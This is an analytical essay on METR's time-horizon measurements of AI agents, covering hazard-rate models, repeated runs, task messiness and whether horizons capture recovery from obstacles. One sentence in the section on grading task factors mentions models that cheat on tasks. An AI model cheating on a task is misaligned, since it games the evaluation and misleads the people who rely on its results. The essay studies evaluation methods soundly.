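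These examples differ in how much recovery they need. The canal is an enormous chain of routine steps. An Arctic voyage takes long partly because ice and weather keep disrupting the plan, and a new theory takes long partly because its author cannot know in advance which ideas will fail. Measuring them by human time puts them all on the same scale, regardless of how much recovery each one needs.

Human difficulty may also be a poor guide to difficulty for a machine. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* points out that long multiplication gets harder for a person with every extra digit, while a calculator gets every answer right until the result is too large for it. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, the way a degree Celsius always represents the same change in temperature.

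Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI well across METR's software tasks as a whole. They also cite earlier studies that found a weak link for video understanding and for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In a note, Kwa discusses SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs. OpenAI found no correlation there between a job's price and a model's success rate, and Kwa does not know why, since price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes.

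Even on METR's tasks, the strength of the link between human time and AI success depends on the range of task lengths. Kwa and colleagues report that human time accounts for 83% of the variation in average success rates between tasks. A commenter on the 2025 post calculated that the figure falls to about 51% without tasks of a minute or less. A METR researcher correctly replied that a narrower range always lowers this number, and that it would be zero for a suite made entirely of 47-minute tasks. But length still doesn't explain about half of the variation among the longer tasks, and hidden traps could be part of the reason.

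Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR's tasks are representative of real ones and test only how well human time predicts success on them. Even if human time predicts success well on orderly tasks, it may predict it poorly on untidy work.

Some readers of the essay replied that the trend needs no theory. People rely on language models improving regularly with scale without knowing why they do, and METR likewise defends an observed pattern in its paper. This defence is reasonable for predicting next year's horizon on similar tasks, but it does not help to decide whether a horizon captures recovery, because that depends on what the tasks require.

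The METR researcher's defence of human time may even help the critics. The researcher argues that a harder task can naturally be seen as several easier ones combined, as getting groceries means driving to the shop, shopping and driving back, so human time should grow exponentially with complexity. But a task built this way can be very long and contain no surprises. A shop closing while the driver is on the way would test recovery, but that can't happen in a static environment.

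A commenter on the essay gives a better reply, which is that people working on long intellectual tasks spend little of their time typing or doing simple calculations. They spend most of it on search, which means trying approaches, learning which ones fail and revising their understanding of the problem. On this account, shovelling a canal is the wrong comparison, and human time is a rough measure of how much trial and error a problem needs.

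Some of METR's longer tasks fit this description, and they seem hard to solve by rote. In one HCAST task, the agent has to fix a subtle bug in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. In a RE-Bench problem, the agent receives a language model whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words) are in the wrong order, and has to restore as much of the model's original performance as it can. Practice on other machine-learning problems would help, but the agent still has to work out what is wrong with this model. The difficulty is hidden, but the environment doesn't change while the agent works, and the goal is measurable.

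## The view that the success curve alone cannot tell

Both sides of the argument about METR's tasks treat longer horizons as evidence of what agents do when they get stuck. A third view is that the curve of success against human time reveals very little about this, because agents that make mistakes and recover from them in quite different ways can have the same curve. Messier tasks would not solve this, because the curve would still be based only on whether each run passed.

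Routine chaining is the simplest case. Suppose an agent working through a long, familiar job slips at a rate of e per minute of human time, repairs each slip with probability r, and fails the task if any slip stays unrepaired. Its hazard, the rate at which a run goes irrecoverably wrong, is e(1 − r) per minute. The chance that it gets through a task of human time t is

S(t) = exp(−e(1 − r)t)

and setting this to one half gives

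50% horizon = ln 2 / (e(1 − r))

The three invented agents below have the same horizon.

| Agent | Slips per minute (e) | Share repaired (r) | Hazard per minute | 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.01 | 50% | 0.005 | 139 minutes |
| B | 0.005 | none | 0.005 | 139 minutes |
| C | 0.05 | 90% | 0.005 | 139 minutes |

On average, agent C slips about seven times in a 139-minute task and agent B less than once. But the formula depends on e and r only through the product e(1 − r), so the two agents have the same success rate at every task length. More data on success against human time would therefore never distinguish them.

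A planted obstacle would distinguish the three agents. On a 30-minute task, all three succeed 86% of the time. If every run also had to fix one planted problem, and each agent fixed it as often as it fixes its own mistakes, agent C would succeed 77% of the time, agent A 43%, and agent B never.

The formula is only an illustration. METR does not record slips or repairs. The formula also covers only an agent's own mistakes, not hidden difficulties, which occur in particular tasks rather than at a steady rate.

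### A constant chance of failure

METR's early results roughly followed this formula. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) fitted exponential curves to the results that Kwa and colleagues had published. These curves fitted about as well overall as METR's logistic curves, better for some models and worse for others, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. On this account, an agent has a half-life equal to its 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

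Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". The inference about recovery is weaker, because a constant hazard requires only that the balance between slips and repairs stay the same throughout a task. Agent C repairs nine slips in ten, and its hazard is also constant.

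Humans did not fit the pattern. METR's baseliners succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded on about 6% of the 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also gave a more mundane explanation, that the human curve pools people of different ability, which would slow its decline even if each person had a constant hazard.

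### A hazard that appears to fall

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machine parts last:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The number s sets the scale, and k sets the shape. As a task goes on, the hazard falls if k is below 1, rises if k is above 1, and stays constant if k is 1, which gives Ord's half-life curve. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, with values of about 0.6 to 0.9 for the strongest, and about 0.37 for humans.

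The fitted shapes make a large difference away from the 50% point. If three performers all have a two-hour horizon, the Weibull formula gives these success rates:

| Shape of the curve | 15-minute task | 2-hour task | 16-hour task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k = 1, constant hazard | 92% | 50% | 0.4% |
| k = 0.6, typical of agents | 82% | 50% | 9% |
| k = 0.37, humans | 73% | 50% | 22% |

Ord withdrew the constant hazard in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, mainly because every model in these results had a k below 1. The gap between METR's two published horizons is also consistent with a declining hazard. A constant hazard would make the 80% horizon about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter, which corresponds to a k between about 0.6 and 0.8.

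Hamilton takes the falling hazard as a sign that agents succeed by overcoming problems as they go. He also notes that larger models make fewer errors but have no lower k, so they do not seem to get better at reducing their hazard during a task, as humans do. If he is right, horizons have grown because models make fewer errors, and recovery has hardly improved.

The slip-and-repair formula points to a problem with this reading. If an agent starts to repair more of its slips, and does so equally well early and late in a task, its hazard shrinks by the same proportion throughout. This changes the scale s but not k. A constant k across generations of models is therefore what we would expect if recovery had improved steadily. A hazard that falls during a task also need not come from repairs, because an agent may slip less after the first few minutes, once it has understood the instructions.

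The data also do not favour the Weibull curve over METR's logistic one. Hamilton found that each fitted better for seven models. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry tried about a dozen ways of fitting the curve and tested each on tasks left out of the fit. Weibull, logistic and several others predicted about equally well. They differ mostly at very high and very low success rates, which matters for forecasts of reliable work. The method that predicted best gave every model the same slope, so the differences in shape between models are probably mostly noise.

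Barry also found that a few failures on trivial tasks can flatten the curve. When he altered Claude Opus 4.6's data so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so when some occur, the fitted curve becomes shallower everywhere. An agent that occasionally fails at something trivial, regardless of task length, will therefore look like one whose hazard falls with time.

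### Mixing easy and hard tasks

A more basic problem with reading METR's curve as a record of survival is that each point comes from different tasks, and the tasks that take people four hours are not longer versions of the one-hour tasks. Nobody followed agents through a 16-hour task and recorded when each run went wrong.

Suppose a suite contains equal numbers of easy and hard tasks at every length. Agents have a constant hazard on both, with a half-life of eight hours on the easy tasks and 30 minutes on the hard ones.

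| Human time | Success, easy kind | Success, hard kind | Average | Drop in the average over the last hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 92% | 25% | 58% | 42% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 23% |
| 3 hours | 77% | 2% | 39% | 13% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 10% |

The last column gives the share of the remaining successes that each extra hour removes. No hazard in the example falls, but this share falls from 42% to 10%, as it would if the agent became less likely to fail the longer it worked. At one hour, the hard tasks are producing many failures. By four hours they have almost no successes left to lose, so only the slow decline of the easy tasks remains visible. Statisticians call such differences between tasks of the same length heterogeneity. Ord described their effect on the falling share in a footnote to his 2025 essay but does not return to it in the post where he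 withdrew the constant hazard.

Real tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, modelled each METR task's difficulty for AI as partly predicted by its human time and partly specific to the task. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times longer. Two one-hour tasks can therefore differ in difficulty for an agent as much as typical 13-minute and five-hour tasks do.

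Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved the point in Ord's footnote. In Zhao's model, each task has a difficulty multiplier Z, and an agent succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k), where k now describes the hazard within a single task. Zhao shows that the same logistic horizon curve can come from any k at or above a minimum set by the curve's steepness. A larger k requires the tasks to differ more widely in difficulty.

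The minimum is below 1 if the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, and the curve is then compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise. This is true of the invented agent from the explanation of METR's method, with horizons of 24 minutes and two hours, and, going by the point estimates, of 19 of the 20 models that Zhao analysed in TH1.1. In TH1.0, 15 of 32 models had steeper curves, which imply a rising hazard within this statistical model. So the curve can sometimes rule out a falling hazard, but it can never rule out a rising one. Hamilton's estimates of 0.6 to 0.9 are therefore only lower limits on k within tasks. When Zhao simulated data with a constant hazard and widely differing tasks, a Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53, wrongly implying a steeply falling hazard.

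### What a second run of the same task adds

METR runs each task repeatedly, which recovers some of the information that the success curve loses. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its runs on two-hour tasks. If every run is a coin flip, two runs will both succeed on a quarter of the tasks. If the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, two runs will both succeed on half of the tasks. The single-run curve is the same in both cases.

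Zhao uses such pairs to estimate the direction of the hazard. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry as much risk as one run of a two-hour task of the same kind, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long run succeeds. This holds for any mix of easy and hard tasks, provided the mix is the same at both lengths. If the hazard rises, the second hour of a two-hour task is riskier than the first, so the single task that matches two one-hour runs is shorter than two hours. If the hazard falls, the matching task is longer than two hours. In general, the matching task is 2^(1/k) times as long as the task that is run twice.

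For one illustrative curve at the 50% horizon, Zhao's formula gives a 33% chance that both runs succeed if the hazard falls (k = 0.8), 36% if it is constant and 43% if it rises strongly (k = 2). These differences are small, so the method needs many tasks and many runs.

Zhao applied it to METR's public records of about 41,600 runs for TH1.0 and 24,000 for TH1.1, and estimated 1/k for each model, where a value above 1 means a falling hazard. No model's 95% confidence interval was wholly above 1, so the repeated runs did not support the falling hazard that Hamilton and Ord had inferred from the curve. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect a falling hazard, which is weaker than evidence against one.

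Some of the strongest models showed signs of the opposite. For all five TH1.0 models with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the whole interval was below 1, which suggests a rising hazard. GPT-5's estimate was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. At that estimate, two runs of a one-hour task were about as likely to both succeed as one run of a 74-minute task. With a constant hazard, the single task would have to be two hours long. A different analysis of the same records by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, also suggests a rising hazard. The horizon at which four runs in a row succeed was about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, and a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

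The result is much weaker in TH1.1. Nine of the ten strongest models had intervals wholly below 1 across all pairs of runs, but none did when the analysis included only tasks for which METR had timed people. Zhao considers errors in the human times and a changing mix of tasks as possible reasons but cannot confirm either.

The conclusion also depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with METR's data. Runs of the same task must be independent once its difficulty is fixed. If a faulty server spoils several runs launched together, they will all fail for a reason unrelated to the task, and the hazard will appear to rise. Zhao therefore compared runs from different batches to get the TH1.0 figures above. The spread of difficulty must also be the same for short and long tasks, the average curve must really be logistic, and METR must not have chosen which runs to repeat based on the runs' results.

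The assumption that matters most for recovery is that a four-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for longer. METR never observes the same task at two lengths. If the assumption holds, a k above 1 would mean that agents become more likely to fail as they work, perhaps because early errors compound, which would be evidence against their recovering well. Otherwise, it shows only that tasks become harder for an agent faster than they become longer for a person. Distinguishing these explanations would require experiments that vary the length of one task.

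### Why six runs so often agree

Repeated runs are also informative without a hazard model. If an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, six independent runs will all have the same outcome about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5^6). But METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third.

*How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 METR tasks between one and four hours, so the band METR describes, from 90 minutes to three hours, probably holds about seven, and each third is only two or three tasks. Even so, if every attempt at seven tasks were a coin flip, the chance that four or more tasks would give the same result on all six attempts is about 1 in 30,000.

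Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole suite. They calculated that if the runs were independent and the fitted curve gave the right success probability, all of a model's runs on a task would agree about 60% of the time. This is well above 3% because most tasks are far from a given model's horizon, and six runs that each have a 95% chance of success will all succeed 74% of the time. In the data, the runs agreed in 83% of cases, so mixed results were less than half as common as the curve implies (17% instead of 40%).

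To account for this, Nguyen and Fithian gave every task its own difficulty, partly predicted by its human time and partly shared with similar tasks. Because this did not fully explain how similar a model's repeated runs on a task were, they also allowed a task to be unusually hard for one model but not for another of equal overall ability. Their statistical model gives each AI a single ability score and uses human time only to help estimate how difficult the tasks are. After rescaling, these scores match METR's horizons almost perfectly. The horizon is therefore close to a general score, expressed in hours, for how many of METR's tasks a model can solve, and it does not show how the model solved them.

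The unanimous results may mean that specific blockers decide most outcomes. An agent meets the same blocker in every run of a task and either gets past it or does not, whereas random slips would spoil only some runs. A success rate alone does not distinguish these cases. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also notes that accuracy alone cannot identify an agent that fails on a fixed subset of tasks.

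Changes between successive models support this reading. Barry's note for METR lists the six public tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 did not solve every time, including three it never solved. Opus 4.6 solved one of those three in every run, another in 83% of runs, and the last in none. In the second, the agent must guess a hidden formula from limited data, and a slightly lower slip rate would hardly take an agent from never solving it to usually solving it.

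Ordinary slips could also produce much of the agreement if tasks differ enough in how often they cause slips. For six successes in a row to be more likely than not, an agent needs at least an 89% chance of success per run, and for six failures, at most 11%. On two-hour tasks, the hazards at these two thresholds differ by a factor of about 19. By Moss's estimate, that difference is ordinary, since tasks one standard deviation above and below average differ by a factor of 22. If I combine a constant hazard with Moss's spread for tasks at the 50% horizon, six runs should agree on about 40% of tasks. METR's two thirds is higher, but with only seven tasks, the gap could easily be chance.

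Errors in the human times also create apparent differences. METR's note estimates that 80% of single baseliner times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of staff estimates within a factor of four. If a task labelled two hours really takes 30 minutes, an agent with a two-hour horizon will pass it about three times in four instead of half the time, so its six runs will agree more often. Relative to Moss's spread, these errors account for a little under half of the variance when a task's length is an estimate, but only about an eighth when it comes from two successful baseliners. Timing errors therefore explain part of the agreement, and much less of it where METR timed people.

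The scoring can also turn small differences in ability into all-or-nothing results, because METR sets a pass mark on the graded RE-Bench problems. An agent that reliably scores just below the mark fails all six runs, and a slightly better one passes all six, even if neither meets a blocker. The task that Opus 4.5 never solved and Opus 4.6 always solved is a RE-Bench problem, so the pass mark may explain that difference.

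Every agent would fail a broken task in every run. Kwa's January 2026 note for METR mentions broken and unfair tasks as a limit on measuring very high reliability. But if a later model completes a task, earlier models did not fail it because it was broken.

Finally, the six runs may not be fully independent. Researchers at Princeton found that agents tend to choose similar kinds of action each time they repeat a task, though in a varying order. An agent that starts from the same wrong assumption in every run will fail every time because of its own mistake. Kwa and colleagues saw a similar habit in agents that guessed a service's addresses before reading its documentation.

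The repeated runs make it unlikely that routine chaining takes the form of random slips at the same rate on every task of a given length, because such slips would produce far more mixed results than METR sees. The runs do not rule out routine chaining on tasks that differ widely in how error-prone they are. They fit hidden difficulties well, because a hidden difficulty is present in every run, while an agent's random slips should matter most on the tasks with mixed results. Outside changes are barely relevant, since the suite contains almost none.

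Even if blockers decide most outcomes, a longer horizon does not show how agents get past them. In the online-shop task, one agent might expect prices in cents, while another notices the wrong totals and traces the cause. Both could pass all six runs, and METR's data would show six successes for each, although only the second agent recovered from an unexpected obstacle.

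## How messier tasks change measured horizons

METR's curve measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, regardless of how messy the task is. To see how much this leaves out, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make a task resemble messy real work, and scored each HCAST and RE-Bench task by how many it had. They then checked whether agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length predicts, and whether agents were improving more slowly on them.

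They chose features they expected to reflect ways real work is harder than METR's tasks, and to affect how well agents do. Two contractors and one researcher did the labelling.

### Which features concern obstacles

Six of the 16 features describe conditions that produce unexpected obstacles or make it harder to recover from them.

| Feature | When a task has it | Kind of obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
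| Novel situation | An unusual constraint or property causes much of the difficulty | Hidden difficulty |
| Information seeking | The agent has to find out something it could not be expected to know beforehand | Hidden difficulty |
| Unclear causes | It is hard to tell whether an effect comes from the agent's actions or from something else | Hidden difficulty or outside change |
| Changing environment | The environment changes in ways that matter for success, even if the agent does nothing | Outside change |
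| Irreversible mistakes | An early mistake could easily lower the best achievable score for good | The agent's own mistake |
| Hard to reset | The agent cannot easily return to the starting state | The agent's own mistake |

A task counts as a novel situation only if an unusual property makes it hard, so that without that property the work would be much easier or more routine. The novel-situation feature is therefore almost the opposite of routine chaining. The online-shop task with the wrong documentation counts as information seeking, because an agent could learn that prices arrive in cents only by examining what the service sends.

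Kwa and colleagues illustrate unclear causes with an agent trying to speed up a computer network. The network occasionally suffers cascading slowdowns, which the instructions do not mention. If a slowdown follows one of the agent's changes, the agent cannot easily tell whether the change, a rise in demand or chance caused it. It might undo a good change or leave a real fault in place.

The environment counts as changing only if the changes matter for a significant part of the task. Switching off the old login method while the agent is building the shop's program would qualify.

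A task counts as having irreversible mistakes if a professional at the 20th percentile of people with the right background would be more than 20% likely to make a permanently damaging mistake in the first half of the work, such as emailing wrong invoices to customers. A task without this feature can still be hard to reset. For example, an agent that has filled a shared database with test orders may struggle to restore the original state but still be able to finish the job. A reset counts as easy if the agent can retrace its own steps, but not if it has to restore a backup that it had to plan in advance.

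The other ten features are real-world origin, scarce resources, scoring that is not fully automatic, unstated scoring criteria, goals that go beyond the written criteria, no way to check answers, opponents that exploit weak play, real-time coordination, and a need for the agent to modify or improve itself.

The tasks had 3.2 messiness features on average, and none had more than eight. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15.

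### Lower success, similar growth

To measure how messiness affects success, Kwa and colleagues compared each HCAST task's success rate with the rate predicted from its length. Each extra messiness point lowered success by about 8 percentage points relative to the prediction. Messiness scores explained about a quarter of the variation in the difference between actual and predicted rates.

The size of the effect is slightly ambiguous because the paper defines this "excess" success as a difference in one place and as a share of the predicted rate in another. If it is a share, each extra feature would lower success by about 4 percentage points on a task with a predicted success rate of 50%.

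A logistic curve with β = 0.6, which matches the fivefold gap between 50% and 80% horizons, roughly converts the 8-point difference into time. At an agent's 50% horizon, a drop in success from 50% to 42% is equivalent to making the task about 46% longer. An agent with a two-hour horizon on tasks of average messiness would then have a horizon of about 80 minutes on tasks one point messier, and about 20 minutes on tasks with a messiness score of 8.

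Between January 2023 and May 2025, agents' success on tasks that take people less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points on both the messier and the tidier tasks. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. If agents had improved only at chaining routine steps, the gap between messier and tidier tasks should have widened, but it did not.

Together, these findings suggest that mess lowers the level of agents' performance without slowing its growth. Each has weaknesses.

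### How much the findings can bear

Kwa and colleagues warn that their features were "at least somewhat adversarially selected against current models". They looked for features that seemed to trouble the agents of early 2025 and would make any task harder, so the 8-point effect probably overstates how much mess in general affects AI. But this selection makes the growth finding more convincing, because features chosen to match the weaknesses of 2025 models should have hurt those models more than earlier ones, making progress on messy tasks look slower.

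Messier tasks also tend to be longer, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Kwa and colleagues predicted success from length before they looked at messiness, so their method attributed any shared drop in success to length. The true effect of messiness could therefore be larger than 8 points. If the correlation between messiness and length were 0.5, the effect would be about 11 points.

Errors in the human times could instead exaggerate the effect of messiness. METR leaves failed human attempts out of a task's human time, and people probably fail more often on messy tasks. If so, the recorded times for messy tasks are too short, and the success rates predicted from them are too high. Models would then fall short of those predictions partly because the tasks are longer than recorded, not only because they are messy.

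Few short tasks have high messiness scores, so the growth comparison rests on fewer tasks than it seems to. Equal percentage-point gains in success also don't necessarily mean equal growth in horizons. Suppose success rose from 30% to 70% on tidy tasks and from 10% to 50% on messy ones. On the same logistic curve, the tidy horizon would have doubled about 2.8 times and the messy horizon about 3.7 times. If success had instead risen from 50% to 90% on tidy tasks and from 30% to 70% on messy ones, the messy horizon would have grown more slowly. The results rule out a stall on messy tasks, but the messy horizon could still be growing moderately faster or slower than the tidy one.

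The score's most serious weakness for studying recovery is that it adds up very different features. A task taken from real work, with unstated scoring criteria and no way to check the answer, scores 3. A task with a changing environment, unclear causes and irreversible mistakes also scores 3. The first task is vague but need not surprise the agent, while the second would be a severe test of recovery.

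Agents can improve on vague tasks without getting better at recovery. One METR task is to identify the tallest building in the world in 1972. In one run, GPT-4o considered only buildings completed in 1972. The later o1-preview correctly included older buildings. It read the instructions correctly the first time, so no recovery was involved. Some of the 40-point gain on messy tasks may have come from better reading of this kind.

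The score also captures almost nothing about outside changes, because METR's tasks typically have static environments. A feature that almost no task has cannot affect the estimate much, even if it would badly hurt an agent's performance. The 8-point effect therefore mostly reflects the other features, and is weak evidence about how an agent would perform if a service changed halfway through the job.

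The study also provides little evidence about work messier than its own tasks. If the 8-point drop continued in a straight line, an agent that succeeded half the time on tasks of average messiness would succeed about 3% of the time at a score of 9. At a score of 15, its success rate would be negative, which is impossible, so the relationship must bend somewhere. Converting the effect into time avoids negative success rates, but a two-hour horizon would still shrink to about 13 minutes at a score of 9 and to less than two minutes at 15. A research paper could fall anywhere in that range.

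A commenter on *The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that the messiness experiments do not really address the essay's concerns. This seems right for the objection that human time mixes different kinds of difficulty. The study uses human time to predict how well agents should do, so it cannot test whether human time was the right measure.

### Mess and newer models

The 2025 growth finding covers the period up to May of that year, soon after AI companies began to train agents heavily on tasks that a program can grade. A commenter on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* guessed that, from then on, horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks and every seven months on more realistic ones. If the doubling times were 3.5 and seven months, the ratio between the two horizons would grow by a factor of 3.3 each year.

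Even with later models, Kwa and colleagues' comparison could not have shown whether training on gradable tasks does much less for work that no program can grade. Both the tidier and the messier tasks in the study come from HCAST and RE-Bench, which the commenter counts as well-defined, so such training might raise success on both groups equally.

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* reports an analysis similar to the messiness study, but on newer models. The "capabilities spike" is the observation that agents are much stronger on some kinds of task than on others. The author had GPT-5.4 grade each HCAST and RE-Bench task from inside its environment on about 25 factors, most of them yes-or-no. The author then compared these grades with how far four models beat or missed the success rates that their horizons predict. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6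 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

Several factors relate closely to recovery. They include whether the agent can easily undo its mistakes, and whether it is unlikely to have to discard a partly working solution because the task needs a fundamentally different approach. Others are whether known approaches are enough, and whether the task consists of subtasks that each take a person less than 5% of the total time, which makes it resemble routine chaining.

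The author calls the outcome mostly a null result. None of the three factors that seemed most promising in advance had a large effect, and one had an effect opposite to the one expected. One of the three marks tasks that an agent can solve by steadily improving a solution with known approaches, without backtracking, or that are so straightforward that they don't need steady improvement. If newer agents relied on routine work, such tasks should have been clearly easier for them than their length predicts. In a wider set of factors, the only one that made tasks significantly easier was needing nothing beyond known approaches, and its effect was barely significant, on only one of three measures.

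This could mean that messiness reduces the performance of 2026 models less than it did for 2025 models. Kwa and colleagues expected their adjustment for messiness to work less well on models released long after their study. But there are more mundane explanations. Claude Opus 4.6 already succeeds in nearly every run on many of the shorter tasks, so a factor has little room to make those tasks harder or easier than predicted. Most of the information must then come from the longest tasks. There are few of these, and METR often had to estimate how long they take humans. The post also reports tests of one factor at a time, with a strict correction for the number of tests, whereas Kwa and colleagues added up 16 features, which can reveal small effects spread across many features.

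The author also has doubts about the method. GPT-5.4's grades seemed reasonable in a limited spot check, but some factors were defined so vaguely that their grades were hard to judge. A model that cheats scores zero even on a task it could have solved honestly, which could add noise. The author still believes that agents do unusually well on certain kinds of task within METR's suite, and guesses that this depends on how similar a task is to training tasks and whether an agent can improve its answer step by step. The novelty of the approach a task requires may also matter, and it is the only one of these three factors that overlaps much with the obstacle features in METR's messiness score.

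Comparisons between whole task sets show larger differences. According to the same post, METR speculated that agents do better on the MirrorCode benchmark than on TH1.1 because MirrorCode gives them a precise specification they can check, or because companies train on similar tasks. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on tasks assigned by its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. These differences fit the idea that untidy work is harder for agents, but the task sets differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one feature.

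Megan Kinniment, who ran the 2025 messiness experiments, is also first author of the update that introduced TH2. TH2 should be messier than the earlier suites because it includes more open-ended tasks. A 40-hour horizon on TH2 therefore probably reflects messier work than the 12-hour horizon on TH1.1 did. The mess did not necessarily shorten the horizon, because it changes the human times as well as the agents' results.

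### A messier task that was easier for o1

An experiment with a single HCAST task shows how this can happen. The agent has to find a fact in one of many research papers, which are stored in nested folders as PDF files and as LaTeX source (the text from which the PDFs are made). One question was how many tasks the best-performing agent completed according to "the AR report". The answer was four.

Kwa and colleagues made a messier version of the task by replacing the folder names with random numbers and the file names with meaningless ones such as "final" or "my_file". They also removed the report's name from the question and told the agent only that the answer was in one of the files in the main folder. They then ran agents about a hundred times across the two versions and timed people on both.

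| Version | Human time | o1's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 24 minutes | 34% |
| Renamed files, report not named | 53 minutes | 50% |

The messier version took people more than twice as long, but o1 did better on it because the question had changed. In the original version, o1 often searched the files for the phrase "AR report", found nothing because the report was called "ARA report", and guessed an answer. The messier version's question did not name the report, so o1 searched more broadly and found the right file more often.

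The instructions in the original task contained a wrong name, a hidden obstacle from which o1 often failed to recover. It detected that its search had failed but did not try another. The messier version accidentally removed this obstacle, so it required less recovery from the agent even though its folders were untidier.

The result is small and somewhat uncertain. If the hundred runs were all o1's and split evenly between the versions, a gap as wide as the one between 34% and 50% would occur by chance about 16% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The names and the question also changed together, so their effects can't be separated. The renaming may have made the task harder for o1, with the new question more than making up for it. Kwa and colleagues use the experiment to illustrate how hard it is to predict the effect of any feature on agents.

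### How human time absorbs mess

The two versions imply very different horizons for o1. On a logistic curve with β = 0.6, a 34% success rate on the 24-minute version implies a 50% horizon of about 11 minutes, while a 50% success rate on the messier 53-minute version implies one of 53 minutes. If METR's suite had consisted of tasks like this one, making them messier would have multiplied o1's measured horizon by almost five.

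More than half of that increase, on a logarithmic scale, would have occurred without any improvement in o1's performance. If its success rate had stayed at 34% in the messier version, its implied horizon would still have risen from 11 to 25 minutes, because the task now took people longer. Mess that slows people adds to a task's length, and an agent gets credit for the extra length whether or not the mess made the task harder for it.

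Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tidy tasks that take people two hours. Adding mess to all of the tasks, such as misleading documentation, then raises the time people need to four hours. The agent's measured horizon now depends on how far its success rate falls.

| Agent's success on the messier tasks | Measured 50% horizon |
| --- | --- |
| 50% (no change) | 4 hours |
| 40% | 2.5 hours |
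| 35% | 2 hours |
| 20% | 48 minutes |
| 5% | 8 minutes |

Mess lowers an agent's horizon only if it reduces the agent's success rate more than the extra human time predicts. With β = 0.6, if mess doubles the human time, an agent that succeeded in 50% of its runs has to fall below about 35% before its horizon drops. At 35%, the agent fails almost two-thirds of its runs instead of half, but its horizon is unchanged.

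METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method beyond software. In a later note for METR, Kwa reports that horizons were fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, partly because the models perceived screens poorly. He also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. People can look at a screen or find a mug with almost no effort, so human completion times don't reflect how hard these steps are for agents. However, the difficulty comes from poor perception, so these results show little about how agents handle surprises.

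Unfamiliar surroundings have the opposite effect on measured horizons. When METR had agents and outside contractors attempt changes to its own software, the agents did worse than the maintainers' times predicted, but about as well as the contractors' times predicted. In one of these tasks, a step in a data pipeline failed because a folder did not exist. A maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and a contractor in 81. The contractor's time includes learning an unfamiliar project, so a horizon based on contractors' times already allows for agents having to learn it too.

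Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, which may have a similar cause. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, METR's baseliners often spent much of their time reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer. If this overhead accounts for much of the difference between a 5-minute task and a 20-minute task, the longer one would take people more time without being much harder for an agent.

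Human completion time also reflects some kinds of obstacles more than others. A hidden difficulty, such as prices that arrive in cents, slows most people down before they solve it, so it makes the task longer. A baseliner who makes an irreversible mistake fails the task, and METR excludes the attempt, so the human time comes only from people who avoided the mistake. An agent that makes the same mistake still counts as a failure. Unforgiving tasks should therefore lower a measured horizon more than confusing ones do, even if both defeat agents equally often. An outside change, such as a new login method, would probably slow people more often than it stopped them, so the human time would reflect much of the added difficulty, but METR's suites contain too few such changes for this to matter.

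All of this assumes that METR timed people on the task, but it had to estimate the human times for most of the longest tasks in TH1.1. An estimate includes only the obstacles the estimator foresaw. Someone might estimate ten hours for a task, allowing for a difficult algorithm but not for a documentation error that would take a real person three more hours. If an agent fails because of that error, the failure counts against a ten-hour task instead of a 13-hour one, and the agent's measured horizon is slightly too short. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including the estimated ones, the confidence intervals around the horizons widened by 14%. That adjustment does not correct for estimates that are consistently too low, as they would be if estimators tended to overlook obstacles.

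## What happens when tasks are open-ended or graded by people

The messiness study used only METR's own task suite, where a program scores every run. Other studies gave agents work from real codebases, had people grade the results, or measured horizons for other kinds of work. Agents usually did worse in these studies than their published horizons would suggest. Failed recovery explains only part of the drop, and almost none of it in some studies.

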